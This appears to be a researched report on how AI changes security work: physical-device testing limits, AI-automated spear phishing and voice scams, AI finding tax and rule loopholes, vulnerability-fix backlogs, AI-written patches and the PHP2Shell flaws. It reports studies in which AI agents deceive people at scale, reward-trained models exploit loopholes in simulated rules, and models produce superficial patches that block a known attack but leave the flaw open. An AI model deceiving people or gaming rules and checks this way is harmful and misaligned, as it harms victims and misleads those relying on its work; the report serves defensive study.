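An earlier campaign also involved a water utility. TeckNexus' *AI-Assisted OT Attacks* describes a report by the industrial security company Dragos on an unidentified attacker who used commercial AI models and targeted nine Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. The victims included the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. This is evidence that attackers are already using AI models to attack organisations that run physical systems, but not that AI can cause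 physical damage there.

Attackers may also find specialised knowledge easier to obtain. Help Net Security reports that the security company Kaspersky expects them to benefit eventually from the industrial problems that companies describe to public AI models. The information would first have to leak, perhaps through a model trained on the conversations or through theft. PLCBench suggests a more immediate route, since its agents learned what they needed by interacting with the controllers.

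### When each trial needs the device

PLCBench's 240 runs took 118 hours of controller time, or about half an hour each. Runs could happen at the same time on different controllers, but only one at a time on the same controller. Between runs, software restored the controller's starting state and checked that the reset had worked.

At that rate, one controller could complete about 17,500 runs a year, and a million runs would take 57 years. A fuzzer can try a million inputs on a small program in less than an hour. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because each PLCBench run was a whole attack, while a single input to a controller may take only a fraction of a second. Still, extra computing power does not speed up a physical process such as filling a tank. A thousand controllers could finish the million runs in three weeks, but someone would have to buy them, wire them up and replace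 any that broke.

Testing in a working plant is harder still. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, describes operators who must keep services running, have little time for tests, and depend on old equipment and on components whose workings they cannot inspect. Sabin adds that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. This risk limits how much defenders can test. It may also discourage attackers who want to stay hidden, but not those satisfied with any disruption.

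Similar limits apply to other physical products, to different degrees:

- **Firmware** is the software built into a device. If a researcher can copy it and run it in an emulator, a program that imitates the device's hardware, an AI agent can search it much as it would search any other program. The emulator may not reproduce a radio, a sensor or the exact timing of the hardware, however. The Bluetooth device that Bajaj and colleagues tested, for example, needed a person to handle it.
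- **Vehicles** contain many small computers that exchange messages. An agent can test one of them on a workbench, but finding out whether a false message would affect the brakes may take the whole car, in a place where nobody could get hurt.
- **Medical devices** such as infusion pumps are small enough to test without a patient. The harm from a flaw would still depend on the drug, the patient's condition and how quickly a nurse noticed, which a test of the pump alone does not cover.
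- **Chips** begin as design files, which an agent can read and simulate before anyone manufactures them. Simulations run much more slowly than finished chips, and flaws that depend on heat, voltage or precise timing may appear only in the physical product. Manufacturers can sometimes work around a flaw with new firmware, but they cannot rewire a chip they have already sold.

The industrial tests by Zhou and colleagues, AISI, Booz Allen and Frenos did not cover cars, medical devices or chips, so they are a poor guide to how quickly AI-driven searches for flaws in those products could scale. A good simulator would let an agent run many more trials, but the agent could find only flaws that the simulator reproduced, and someone would still have to confirm them on the real device.

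## People and procedures as targets of the search

As with a working plant, an attacker cannot copy a hospital's staff and test attacks on them in private. The staff can also be the easiest way in. Instead of using the flaw in Quillview, the attacker could call the hospital's IT help desk, claim to be a surgeon who has lost a phone, and ask for a new password. Deceiving people into giving away access, information or money is called social engineering. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually with a link to a fake website, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person.

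Defences against these tricks work partly because human attackers have limits. An attacker can hold only one conversation at a time, speaks a few languages at most, gets tired, and has to travel to show up at the front desk. Few people have the patience to read all of an organisation's rules in search of a gap.

Suppose one in 200 of an attacker's calls to help desks succeeds. A person making 40 calls a day would need about a working week for each success, while AI agents could make all 200 calls at once. Staff at a single hospital would soon notice 200 such calls, but if the calls were spread across 200 hospitals, each help desk would have just one odd conversation. AI therefore helps attackers who will take any victim more than those who need to get into a particular hospital.

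### Four defences and the limits behind them

Help desks often check identity by asking for a date of birth, a staff number or a manager's name. An AI agent can quickly collect many such facts about an employee, speak the employee's language and imitate their voice, so correct answers and a familiar voice are weak evidence of identity. But the agent cannot pick up a new badge in person or answer a phone that the real employee still has.

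Requiring two people to approve each large payment guards against one careless or dishonest employee. To deceive both, an attacker used to have to keep up two roles, but AI agents can pose as the finance director to one approver and the supplier to the other at the same time. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, Belfer Center, 2021) cites a 2019 report of fraudsters who used an AI-imitated voice to steal £200,000. The requirement still helps if the second approver checks the payment against something independent, such as a signed contract. The attacker also needs a bank account to receive the money.

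AI can weaken rate limits that exist only because each attempt takes effort. It does not change limits that a server enforces, such as locking an account after five wrong passwords, because the server counts attempts no matter who makes them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and Schneier reports that perhaps half used stolen identities. Those comments were crude, but a language model could word each one differently. A help desk that keeps no record of refused callers has a similar weakness, since five calls in five voices seem to come from five people.

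An organisation is also harder to deceive if outsiders do not know who approves invoices or which conference a researcher will attend. AI makes it easy to gather such details, but only if someone has published them. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) looked for public information linked to the email addresses of 7,741 employees at a German university, TU Braunschweig. They found some for 52% of the employees, which left the other 48% still protected by obscurity, at least from a simple web search.

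### What the phishing trials measured

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial. The researchers divided 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, into four groups and tracked who clicked a link. Ordinary spam got 12% of recipients to click, and email written by human experts got 54%. An AI tool that researched each person and wrote the email also got 54%, or 56% when a person helped. The tool's research was accurate and useful for 88% of the targets.

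The tie between AI and experts is limited evidence that they are equally effective. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, whereas the tool tailored each of its emails. With about 25 people in a group, a result of 54% is consistent with a true click rate of about 35% to 72%. The researchers had also told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, which probably made them more likely to click. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, published in a journal in June 2026, reports the same results, so its later date does not mean that newer models were tested.

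Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger trial as part of the university's phishing training.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row, which is the share of emails sent instead of delivered.

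The person, a senior security researcher, had a much higher click rate than the AI but needed seven minutes per email. Writing to all 3,310 people in the AI group would have taken the researcher about 386 hours and, at that click rate, produced about 800 clicks. The AI emails produced 330 clicks on a total budget of about $150, and personalising each email cost about $0.03. An attacker who needs only a few clicks has little reason to pay a person to write better emails.

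Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because most of the generic emails went to staff about whom no information was public, and these staff seem to click less. Among staff with public information, click rates were 5.6–7.6% for the generic AI email and 6.3–12.7% for the personalised emails, depending on how much was public. Averaged over the three levels of information, personalisation raised the rate about 1.5-fold. This estimate is also rough, because the generic comparison groups had only about 100 people each.

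More information did not make the emails more effective. Staff with the longest profiles clicked the personalised email 6.3% of the time, barely more often than the generic one. These staff may have been more careful, or the AI may have made poor use of long profiles, since it kept less of the original wording when it had more material.

The trial could also understate what attackers can do. The researchers used open-weight models on their own hardware, and the university had warned staff about phishing a week before the first emails. On the other hand, the emails bypassed the spam filter. Because Heiding's participants expected marketing and the university's staff expected phishing, the gap between 54% and 10% probably reflects the recipients more than the models.

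### From a click to a loss

After a recipient clicks, an attacker usually still needs them to enter a password, approve a login or send money, and some people stop at each step. Suppose that 10% of 3,310 recipients click, 30% of those enter a working password, and a second login check blocks 90% of the attacker's attempts to use those passwords. The attacker would get into about ten accounts. The 30% and 90% figures are invented, but the example shows how much lower the rate of successful attacks can be than the click rate. Even a low success rate may offer little protection, because one account can be enough for an attacker.

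*Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025) used a fake Amazon login page to test whether emails could collect credentials, not just clicks. The researchers sent 12 emails, recipients opened four, and three attempts collected credentials. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 57%.

Larger tests of this kind are rare partly because stealing real passwords or money from participants would be unethical, so researchers often ask people how they judge a message or what they would do with it. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked, and the study cites ethical concerns as the reason for not measuring success directly. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied how much workplace detail each email contained, then asked participants how convincing it was and what they would do. An earlier pilot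 with 25 people, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), compared text messages written by GPT-4 and by people, and also relied on what participants said they would do. These answers may not match how people behave when they are busy and reading less carefully.

Phone calls are harder still to study realistically. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), AI voice bots phoned participants playing a company's staff ("vishing" is phishing by voice). Each participant was given both public and sensitive information and took three calls without knowing the callers were automated. The researchers ran the experiment in four waves to see whether knowing more about the study made people more guarded. This design measures whether people disclose information, which matters more than whether they click a link, but the participants had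 little to lose because the secrets were not their own. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) compared how people perceived AI and human voices in the opening seconds of scam calls. The recordings contained no requests, so the experiment could test whether a voice sounded human but not whether people would comply with a request.

### The human share of breaches

The most common figure for human involvement in data breaches comes from the telecoms company Verizon, which analyses thousands of them each year. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that people contributed to 62% of breaches in the latest edition of Verizon's annual report. The share was around 60% a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

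Deception accounts for only part of this. DomainTools reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition: attackers misused credentials in 32% of breaches, manipulated people in 23%, benefited from errors in 14%, and relied on someone interacting with malware in 7%. The categories overlap, so their 76% total counts some breaches more than once. If an attacker tricks a nurse into revealing a password and then logs in with it, the breach counts as both manipulation and credential misuse. Credential misuse also includes the use of passwords that attackers stole without speaking to anyone. For 2026, NINJIO, which sells security training, puts social engineering at 16% of breach patterns.

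The 62% is therefore a poor estimate of how many breaches more persuasive AI could cause. It also does not mean that only 38% of breaches involve software flaws, because one breach can involve both a flaw and a stolen password. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, making this the most common way in for the first time, while 13% began with misused credentials.

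The data cover November 2024 to October 2025, and Verizon (2026) points out that they predate the latest AI models. It also found that click rates were 40% higher on mobile devices. Verizon thinks attackers are turning to fake texts and calls because people have become better at spotting phishing emails.

### Why people are harder to search than code

A researcher can crash a private copy of Quillview a million times, and a document that crashes it once will usually crash it again. An attacker can't test a message privately on the hospital's receptionist, whose response may also vary. The receptionist might click a link in the message on Monday but not on Tuesday, or phone a colleague to ask whether the message is genuine.

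People respond differently to the same message, so comparing two messages requires many recipients. If one version gets 10% of recipients to click and another gets 12%, a standard test would need about 3,800 recipients for each version to detect the difference reliably. Heiding and colleagues' tool can revise its approach after each success or failure, but it would learn slowly from differences this small.

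Each attempt may also alert the target. Suppose each recipient of an email has a 10% chance of clicking and a 1% chance of reporting it. If 22 people receive it, the chance that somebody clicks is 90%, and the chance that somebody reports it is only 20%. If 500 people receive it, somebody almost certainly reports it. An attacker can therefore succeed with a mediocre message, but can't quietly perfect it on one organisation's staff. Spreading the trials across many organisations would help, unless they share their reports. An attacker could also rehearse on a language model playing the receptionist, but this would help only to the extent that the model reacted as the real person would.

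People can learn too, though they can't be updated like software. In the university's 2024 training exercises, 5–7% of staff clicked on generic phishing emails, compared with about 4% in the later trial. Czybik and colleagues suggest that awareness may have improved, but also that more staff may have been on holiday.

### Loopholes in laws and rules

An attacker can search written rules without contacting anyone. Schneier compares a tax code to software that takes a person's finances as input and calculates the tax. A loophole is something the rules allow but their writers did not intend. For example, companies combined Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to take advantage of how several countries' laws interacted and move profits to places with little or no tax. An error in the 2017 US tax law gave some bereaved military families surprise bills of $10,000 or more, but it was not a loophole because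 nobody could use it to pay less.

Tax lawyers and accountants already look for loopholes, but Schneier expects AI to search faster and consider more combinations, possibly finding far more than governments can close. Such a search needs rules that a computer can process, a goal, and feedback on whether an idea worked. In 2021, Schneier thought financial rules would probably be the first targets because they are relatively precise, and that ambiguity would protect most other rules for some time.

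Experiments since then support the idea that AI can find loopholes. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave two models from 2024 the legal texts, starting facts and goals behind 36 known US tax strategies. A tax expert judged that 18 of the 72 strategies the models proposed would work. One of these appeared to be new. It assigned most of an investment's loss to the taxpayer, which reduced their tax bill, and most of the matching gain to other people.

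Checking the strategies was harder. The researchers altered each of the 36 known strategies so that it would certainly fail, then asked three newer models whether the results were viable. The models still accepted between 12 and 20 of them. Human checking is expensive, as it is for software flaws. Each strategy in the collection took a specialist lawyer at least nine hours to write up and verify, and many such lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. The new strategy received the top grade in the experiment, but *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), by the same three researchers, describes what appears to be the same strategy as "probably a loser in court".

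A crash confirms a software flaw in seconds, whereas a tax strategy is only really tested if the authorities challenge it, which may take years. Unlike an exploit, which has to work, a tax strategy can save the taxpayer money even if it is legally invalid, because the authorities might never examine it. A strategy with a reasonable legal basis may also avoid penalties even if it would lose in court.

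Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, got faster feedback by simulating the rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems, including 32 based on real rules whose loopholes regulators later closed. They removed those fixes and trained an open-weight model by rewarding plans that scored well, without asking it to find loopholes. The trained model rediscovered 61% of the closed loopholes. However, the same model without this training found 54% when it was sampled many times, and in 20 fictional settings the untrained model did better, with 61% against 52%.

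The real loopholes were already public, so the model may have learned about some of them before the experiment. Its plan for cheap air travel, for example, mentioned "hidden city" tickets by name, a well-known trick in which the traveller leaves at a stopover. Another language model ran the simulation and judged whether each plan matched a known loophole. Human reviewers agreed with its judgment on 93 of 100 pairs. This is good evidence that the matches were real, but not that a new loophole would work outside the simulation. Liu and colleagues say human experts would first have to verify any new loophole. They also found that closing loopholes one at a time often failed, because later plans complied with the new wording but kept the same trick.

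Finding flaws in unfamiliar legislation was much harder for mid-2025 models. For *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers planted serious flaws in existing laws, and the best of six models found 10% of them. The margin of error was larger than the score, and today's models would probably do better. The test accepted only the planted flaw as correct, though real laws may contain many others.

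Such flaws can do a lot of damage. Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901, but it became clear only in 2017 how other countries' citizenship laws affected sitting members. The discovery, which people made without AI, forced out the deputy prime minister and disrupted the government for about 18 months.

Translating laws into formal rules would make them easier to test. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) exposed a loophole this way in one worked example, but found that language models could not yet translate laws well enough. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) also used models to translate US tax law, and needed conventional logic software to find contradictions reliably. People could test a formal version privately, but it would contain only one interpretation of the law. Unlike a computer,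 which runs whatever its code allows, a judge might choose another interpretation or refuse to accept an absurd result.

### Controls that work even when people are fooled

Employees can also notice things that an attacker has no way to know. A help-desk worker may remember that the surgeon is on holiday, and a bookkeeper may wonder why a familiar supplier has changed banks. It is unclear how often this stops an attack. In the TU Braunschweig trial, nobody reported the 12 emails with the fake Amazon page, but the university had told staff to delete suspicious emails, so the trial was not a good test of reporting. People can also trust machines too readily. Schneier describes an experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot guide in a simulated emergency, although they had just seen it navigate badly.

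Reports of a phishing email may come too late for the first victim, since NINJIO puts the median time from a phishing email to someone entering a password at under 60 seconds. A quick report could still protect everyone who has not yet opened the message.

AI can also help detect phishing emails. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Because the test included so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which would make the detector unusable in an office that receives thousands of emails a day.

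Some controls work even if nobody spots the fake. With phishing-resistant login, a device holds a secret key that works only with the real website's address. If a nurse follows a link to a convincing copy of the site at a different address, the browser won't use the key there, and the nurse has no password to give away. This protection fails if the help desk will register a new key for any caller with a plausible story, so replacing a key needs an identity check at least as strong as the login.

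Call-backs protect payments in a similar way. If a caller who sounds like the finance director demands an urgent transfer, the bookkeeper hangs up and calls the number already in the company's records. The real director should answer that call, however good the imitation was. To get around this, the attacker would have to change the records beforehand, take over the director's phone, or persuade the bookkeeper to skip the call. The payment system can make the call harder to skip by holding every large transfer until a second person confirms that it took place.

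Some deceptions will still succeed. Researchers at BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the university trial, advise assuming that attackers will eventually take over some accounts and limiting the damage in advance. At the hospital, a surgeon's account might open the records of that surgeon's patients but be unable to change other people's passwords. An attacker who took over the surgeon's account by deceiving the help desk would then have those patients' records, but would need another weakness to reach the rest.

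## Why flaws stay open after they are found

A hospital can't repair a flaw in someone else's software. It has to wait for the maintainer to fix the flaw, and often for other companies to pass the fix on. Faster discovery therefore leaves more known flaws open at any moment, even if repairs take no longer than before. If each flaw takes four months to close, finding 30 a month leaves about 120 open at a time, and finding 90 a month leaves about 360.

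### From a confirmed flaw to an installed fix

In the Quillview example, the repair might go like this:

| Date | What happens | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 15 | The maintainer receives the report | – |
| April 10 | He finishes writing the fix | He works on Quillview only at weekends |
| April 25 | He finishes testing it | Old documents still have to open correctly |
| May 12 | He releases the new version, and the CVE record becomes public | He also adapts the fix to older versions that people still use |
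| July 8 | The document server's maker releases an update that includes the new Quillview | The company tests it with its own product and releases updates quarterly |
| September 20 | The hospital installs the update | The IT team can stop the server only on certain Sundays |

The whole process takes 189 days, and writing the fix takes 26 of them. Even if an AI agent had written the fix in an hour, the hospital might have gained nothing, because the server's maker would probably still have waited for its July release. The last 131 days are also the most dangerous, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of Quillview and see what the maintainer changed.

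Studies of real software have found long delays at these later steps. Lbath and colleagues cite one in which projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to the libraries they used, and 3% of the updates stopped the project from building. In another study, most projects kept outdated libraries. Silent automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual ones. Most of this research predates AI agents, so it describes delays that already existed when AI-driven discovery began.

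### When reports arrive faster than repairs

Suppose a software maker's security team receives 30 actionable reports a month and can fix 40. It has enough spare capacity to recover from a busy week, so the queue stays short. If reports triple to 90, the team still fixes 40, and the backlog grows by 50 a month. After six months 300 reports are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half months if the team takes them in order. If reports then fall back to 30 a month, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a month and takes two and a half years to clear.

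For a stable queue, the average time from a report's arrival to its fix is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

If a team can handle 40 reports a month and receives 30, a report takes about three days on average to be handled. With 36 reports a month it takes about a week, and with 39 it takes a month. A small increase in reports can therefore make a team that is near capacity much slower.

This is a standard result for a single queue. It assumes that reports arrive independently at a constant average rate, that repair times follow an exponential distribution, and that the team takes one report at a time. It also assumes that the queue has settled, which never happens if arrivals match or exceed capacity. Real teams work on several fixes at once and wait for test results and release dates, so three days would be far too optimistic for most of them.

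Fixing severe flaws first helps a great deal. If 10 of the 90 monthly reports are severe and the team drops everything else for them, each takes about a day on average under the same assumptions. The backlog still grows by 50 a month, but it consists of less serious flaws. This works only if the team can recognise the severe reports, and triage takes some of the time the team would otherwise spend on fixes.

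Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, extends the idea to a network of connected systems. The work is theoretical, and its simulations use invented figures. Each system has a pool of undiscovered flaws, which new code keeps refilling, and AI multiplies the rate of discovery by *k*. At first, the queue becomes unstable if *k* is greater than

capacity / (arrivals without AI).

For the team above, this ratio is 40/30, so discovering flaws a third faster would use up its spare capacity. The overload can be temporary, because discoveries slow as fewer undiscovered flaws remain. In the long run, the queue is stable if average arrivals stay below average capacity, although the backlog from the surge may take years to clear.

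Faghani then connects the backlog to the spread of an attack. A system with *B* unfixed flaws has a susceptibility of 1 − e^(−*ζB*), where *ζ* determines how much each flaw matters. At the value used in most of the simulations, 0.55, one unfixed flaw gives a susceptibility of 0.42 and three give 0.81. Clearing most of a long backlog may therefore achieve little until only a few flaws are left. An intrusion tends to die out if

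*κρ* < *δ*,

where *κ* is the overall strength of spread, *ρ* measures how easily the network's links carry an attack given the current backlogs, and *δ* is the rate at which defenders contain compromised systems. Roughly speaking, each compromised system must pass the attack to fewer than one other before someone contains it. A large backlog could thus remain a local problem in a network with strong internal barriers, while a small one could be dangerous in a network without them.

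In one simulation, AI made discovery eight times as fast in a network of 260 systems, a few of which had many connections. Doubling repair capacity gave a final risk score of 0.657, weakening the links between systems by 60% gave 0.828, and doing both gave 0.623. Faghani argues that dividing up such a network can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster repair does, but in these results faster repair lowered the risk score much more. The simulation also represents an extreme case, since even with both measures, attackers compromised a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within about 2.4 of the 70 time steps. The model can help show how backlogs and connections could interact, but a company can't use it to decide whether to spend money on faster repair or weaker links.

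### How long repairs have taken

Measured repair times have so far changed much less than one might expect from the queue model. The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerabilities from outside researchers and gives software makers 120 days to fix them. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

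One explanation is that many companies schedule their work around the deadline. A fix that takes two weeks to write may still wait for a release in the third month, so a team could take on more work before it started missing deadlines. The sample also includes only flaws that have been fixed, so a flaw in a backlog does not affect the median until someone fixes it. The most recent quarter's median was 148 days, the highest in the series. That could be an early sign of overload, but it comes from only six weeks of data and 28 fixes.

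Chrome's developers have become slightly faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. Their median time was 50 days in 2020–2023, 44 in 2025 and 36–45 in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, they fixed the flaw in 16–26 days. Such reports may come with better evidence, or the flaws may be easier or more urgent to fix.

These medians leave out the reports that nobody fixes. Lbath and colleagues also compared how many reports led to a fix, depending on how they reached the software's owner:

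| Programme | How reports reach the owner | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the project's own testing | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, another AI system | Selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
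| Patch the Planet | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Anthropic divides the same 5,087 reports slightly differently, but the percentages are the same.

Bulk reporting was a problem before language models. Syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel automatically, had a similar share of its reports fixed in 2019–2023. The best results came from small programmes that selected their reports carefully and from testing built into a project's own work. This fits the experience of a few large software makers, which have produced many more fixes by scanning their own code.

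The table doesn't prove that the route caused these differences. Project Zero mostly reports to large companies with paid security staff, while Anthropic's reports went to 680 open-source projects, many of which probably depend on volunteers. Severity also matters, because maintainers can reasonably leave minor flaws for later. Anthropic prioritizes severe findings for outside review, so the reviewed reports should be more urgent on average as well as more reliable. The reports it sends directly may include false positives, which don't need fixing.

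The age of the reports also makes the share of flaws fixed harder to interpret. On May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 fixes, or 6%. By November 2 the share was 12%, but more than two thirds of the reports were less than six months old. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* divides the May reports into 467 that were validated and 1,129 sent without validation. This split makes it possible to check how much age could explain.

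If all 464 fixes for reviewed reports were for the oldest 467, maintainers would have fixed 99% of those and not reached the newer ones. Age could therefore account for almost all of the unfixed reviewed reports, though maintainers are unlikely to have worked in such strict order. Age can't account for almost all of the unfixed direct reports, because even if all 165 fixes were for the 1,129 reports sent by May, at least 85% of those were still open after more than five months, as far as Anthropic knew. Some of these may have been duplicates, false alarms or flaws that maintainers chose not to fix.

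Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports by November, nearly six times the number of known fixes. The count of fixes also somewhat overstates the reports' effect, because Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, found several flaws that maintainers appeared to have fixed before Anthropic reported them.

### What AI-written patches can and can't speed up

The obvious response to a backlog is to have AI write the fixes too. Pesoli and colleagues argue that this moves the shortage to reviewing and releasing them. In their cost model, the cost of an accepted fix is

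(search + validation + preparing the fix + review and release) / (number of real flaws).

In an invented example, a search costs $100 and finds 50 real flaws. Validation costs $5,000, writing the fixes and their tests costs $20,000, and review and release cost another $20,000, so each accepted fix costs about $900. If writing the fixes and tests were free, each would cost about $500. Making the search free as well would save only another $2 per fix. Cheap patches therefore help less than one might hope if people still have to review every one.

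Review matters because a patch can pass a simple test and still be wrong. A Quillview patch that rejected only 300-character titles would stop the researcher's test document from crashing the program, but a 301-character title would still work as an attack. A patch that rejected every document with a title would close the flaw but make Quillview useless. A good review therefore includes trying other versions of the attack, running the program's ordinary tests and checking whether the patch removes the cause.

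*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a study by the password-manager company 1Password, tested how often models get this right. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts to fix six recently disclosed flaws, including ones in Linux and Chrome. Each proper fix required changes in several places. The researchers varied the instructions, some of which contained errors, and excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

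| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw without other harmful changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaved | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Most of the failures were incomplete fixes. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, 49.3% of the patches left a way to exploit the original flaw, 2.3% introduced a new flaw and 2.2% did both. The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean. The share of clean patches was 31% when all the guidance was correct and 15% when it included wrong information about the cause or the fix.

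More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. One flaw was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, which passed outside input to a component that could run it as commands. Both models often patched this by altering certain characters in the input to make the known attack harmless. A sound fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so that no input can run as commands.

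An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. About one patch in four was clean, so each clean patch cost roughly $8–11 in computing, and someone still had to identify it. The test was deliberately hard, with complex flaws, and 1Password reports feedback that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. Stronger models have appeared since, and simple flaws such as Quillview's should be much easier to fix.

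A second AI model could do some of the reviewing. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a model agreed with a careful human reading of a fix 85% of the time. If such a reviewer misjudged 15% of both clean and faulty patches, and 26 out of 100 patches were clean, it would accept about 22 of the clean patches and 11 of the faulty ones, so a third of the patches it accepted would be faulty. The 85% and 26% figures come from different tests, but the calculation shows that a fairly accurate reviewer isn't enough when most patches are faulty.

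OpenAI's Defense Factory has had much better results, with only 0.53% of fixes rolled back. *The defender's window is closing* makes clear that these fixes were for OpenAI's own systems, not for outside partners. Agents reproduce each flaw in a fresh copy of the service, write a patch, and retest the flaw along with the service's normal behaviour. People then review changes with potentially serious consequences and check the deployed fix.

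The two companies counted different patches, which helps explain the contrast with 1Password's 53.9%. 1Password judged every patch that a model produced, whereas OpenAI counted only fixes that had already passed its tests and review. OpenAI also had access to the running services and the engineers who owned them. Even so, it found in follow-up checks that some patches merged into the code had not reached every machine. OpenAI doesn't give the number of fixes, and its rollback rate may miss incomplete ones.

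Outside maintainers accept many AI-assisted patches when they are well prepared. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme run with Trail of Bits, engineers review findings before maintainers see them and help write patches and tests. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the programme's patches, although only 24% of the flaws it reported were fixed. Maintainers also merged every fix submitted by PortGPT, an agent that adapts fixes to older versions of the Linux kernel.

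### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that had been in the code for more than a decade. The Hacker News reports that the flaws were in PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code was secure.

People had known about part of PHP's security problem for two years. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but these remained unfixed because nobody could exploit them. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the PHP Foundation found one of the flaws that year but could not agree on a fix. The foundation now wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for more security work.

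In 2026 the security company Calif built working exploits with some help from AI. Such work is especially awkward for maintainers with long backlogs. They have to set aside bugs that look harmless, and better AI systems can later find ways to exploit those same bugs.

Researchers at Calif, OpenAI and the security company Wiz all found and reported the flaws. Because three separate groups had found them, it was risky to assume that attackers didn't know about them. The finders and the developers had planned to disclose the flaws on October 22, but details leaked on October 20. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out. The attempt also came before the leak, so the attacker had either found a flaw independently or heard about it earlier.

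Because several people sometimes find the same flaw, Linux kernel maintainers now ask researchers to treat any bug found with a language model as public, on the assumption that others can find it too. This removes the secrecy that normally gives a maintainer time to prepare a fix, but the PHP case suggests that the secrecy may not help much.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attack activity began almost immediately after the fixes were released. Meanwhile, InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether the update had worked. The PHP team had fixed four version lines, 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers ran outdated versions. Their operators might have to move to a newer line, which can break old websites, or rely on a fix from their Linux supplier.

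The flaws set off a worldwide rush to install the fixes, according to Kerner's *PHP2Shell explained* (2026). Whittaker judges that the world largely avoided a wave of mass hacks.

On October 26, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further flaw that could let attackers run their own code and would not get an emergency fix. Operators who had just finished one urgent update would therefore have to plan another.

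### When hurrying causes an outage

Operators have good reason not to install every update immediately. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The update was not a fix for a vulnerability, but a hurried fix can fail in the same way. Many IT teams therefore test an update on a few machines and wait before installing it on the rest.

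Whether a team should test an update before installing it depends on how soon attackers are likely to exploit the flaw. Suppose the update has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 outage, which two weeks of testing would prevent. Testing then saves an average of $500. If a successful attack would cost $500,000 and the chance of one is 0.001% a day, waiting two weeks costs an average of $70, so the team should test. If AI helps attackers raise the daily chance to 0.1%, the average cost of waiting rises to $7,000, and the team should install the update immediately.

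These figures are invented, and few teams know their own. The calculation also changes if an outage could hurt someone. A hospital might accept two weeks of exposure on its document server to avoid losing access to patient records during surgery. If it has a spare server, it might instead install the update there first and switch over once that works, which removes much of the conflict.

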